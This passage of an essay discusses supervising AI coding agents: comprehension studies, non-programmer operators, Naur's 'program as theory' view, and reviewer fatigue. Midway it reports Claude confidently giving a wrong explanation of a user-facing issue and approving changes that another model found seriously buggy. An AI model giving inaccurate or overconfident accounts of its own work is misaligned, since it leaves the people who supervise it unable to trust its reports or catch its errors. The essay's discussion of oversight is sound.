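The agent also hid differences in skill. Students who knew more about web programming did better on the first task when they used the chatbot, but not when they used the agent. An employer who judges applicants by what they produce with an agent may therefore be unable to tell which of them understand the work.

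The study used small tasks and an old model, GPT-4.1. Professionals might review more carefully than students working for extra credit. They would also normally have an agent for the next task, so the loss on the extension matters less for them. The comprehension result is more worrying for supervision, because a supervisor who doesn't know what the code does has to rely on the agent's account of it. But the study covered only one session, so it can't show whether people who work this way for years fail to develop judgment.

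### Supervising without training as a programmer

The operator of the healthcare platform in Ferris and Bonilla's study never had that apprenticeship. She needed to know what each check covered and what she could conclude from its result, but she didn't need to follow every technical decision. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question separately and compared their reasons. She learned these skills from failures on a live system, which is a risky way to learn if the system handles a clinic's payroll.

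Narayanan and Kapoor expect that such people won't replace engineers. They point out that the creators of FORTRAN, an early programming language, and its successors also hoped to let anyone program, but judgment turned out to be harder than learning the language. FORTRAN did widen access, though. Ferris and Bonilla recall that programmers stopped checking every machine instruction and came to rely on test suites and proofs. The operator's experience suggests that people who know a business well can supervise some of its software, especially the parts whose results they can see.

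### Whether anyone needs to know the whole program

The Claude Code team goes further than either example, claiming that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code and that nobody needs to. An engineer can ask Claude to explain whichever part matters at the time. The team also has an ownership rule, which Wang summarizes as "You land it, you own it".

In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, the pseudonymous claudenews (2026) accepts that many teams get by with partial knowledge most of the time, but objects to the claim that they don't need more. Claude both writes the code and explains it, so teams need some way to notice when the explanation is confidently wrong. The team's own account describes a model giving a neat answer about a reported issue that was wrong in a way that mattered to users. The developer paddo had a second company's model review 51 changes that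 Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. These results come from one developer's logs, but they suggest that Claude's opinion of its own code isn't enough.

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program is essentially a theory in its developers' heads. According to Capgemini's *How insights from cognitive science and social psychology explain why software knowledge*, someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the real world, justify each part, and respond sensibly to requests for change. Naur thought that documents could never fully capture the theory, and that a program "dies" when the people who understand it leave, even if it keeps running.

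Agents weaken Naur's argument because they can read an entire codebase and its history in minutes, which no new employee could. An agent could easily explain that the billing system checks for an earlier payment before retrying, and could say why if the session log survives. But if nobody wrote down that some customers have two $20 subscriptions, the agent can't learn this from the code. The team may not need anyone who knows all the code, but it does need someone who knows the customers and recognizes when that knowledge matters to a change.

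Willison (2026) reaches a similar view in a response to Narayanan and Kapoor. He finds that AI helps him decide and verify as well as write, so he doesn't think it shortens only the writing. He believes his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problems and the agents' solutions.

### What it is like to review all day

Even if the jobs last, people may not want them. Dubey warns of turning "capable people into tired reviewers". Reviewers work to reconstruct what the agent was trying to do but get little in return, because correcting an agent a hundred times doesn't improve their craft the way writing code does. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Willison has described being mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. from supervising agents, and say their experience is similar.

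Others enjoy the change. In *What Remains of Software Engineering*, Paxton (2026) calls deciding what to build and how it fits together "the fun part of software". Paxton thinks reading every line is increasingly a waste of a person's time, and would have agents review the code while a colleague reads their report and judges whether the change was worth making. Paxton also expects AI to write more of the design documents in the long run, and so to take over some of the fun part too.

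The students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the agent even though they knew they understood less with it. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." Another asked why they should learn all this if AI could build it. People who like agents because they require less thought may not become the careful supervisors companies need, and those who love writing code may leave.

Dubey found programmers similarly divided in online discussions, and thinks the fatigue depends on how a team splits up the work. Several of them had settled on letting agents run freely on throwaway code, checking every change to code they cared about, and writing the critical parts by hand. A company could have beginners write some of that critical code, with a senior engineer reviewing it. This would take longer than using an agent, but the beginners would get some of the practice that the company's current reviewers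 had.
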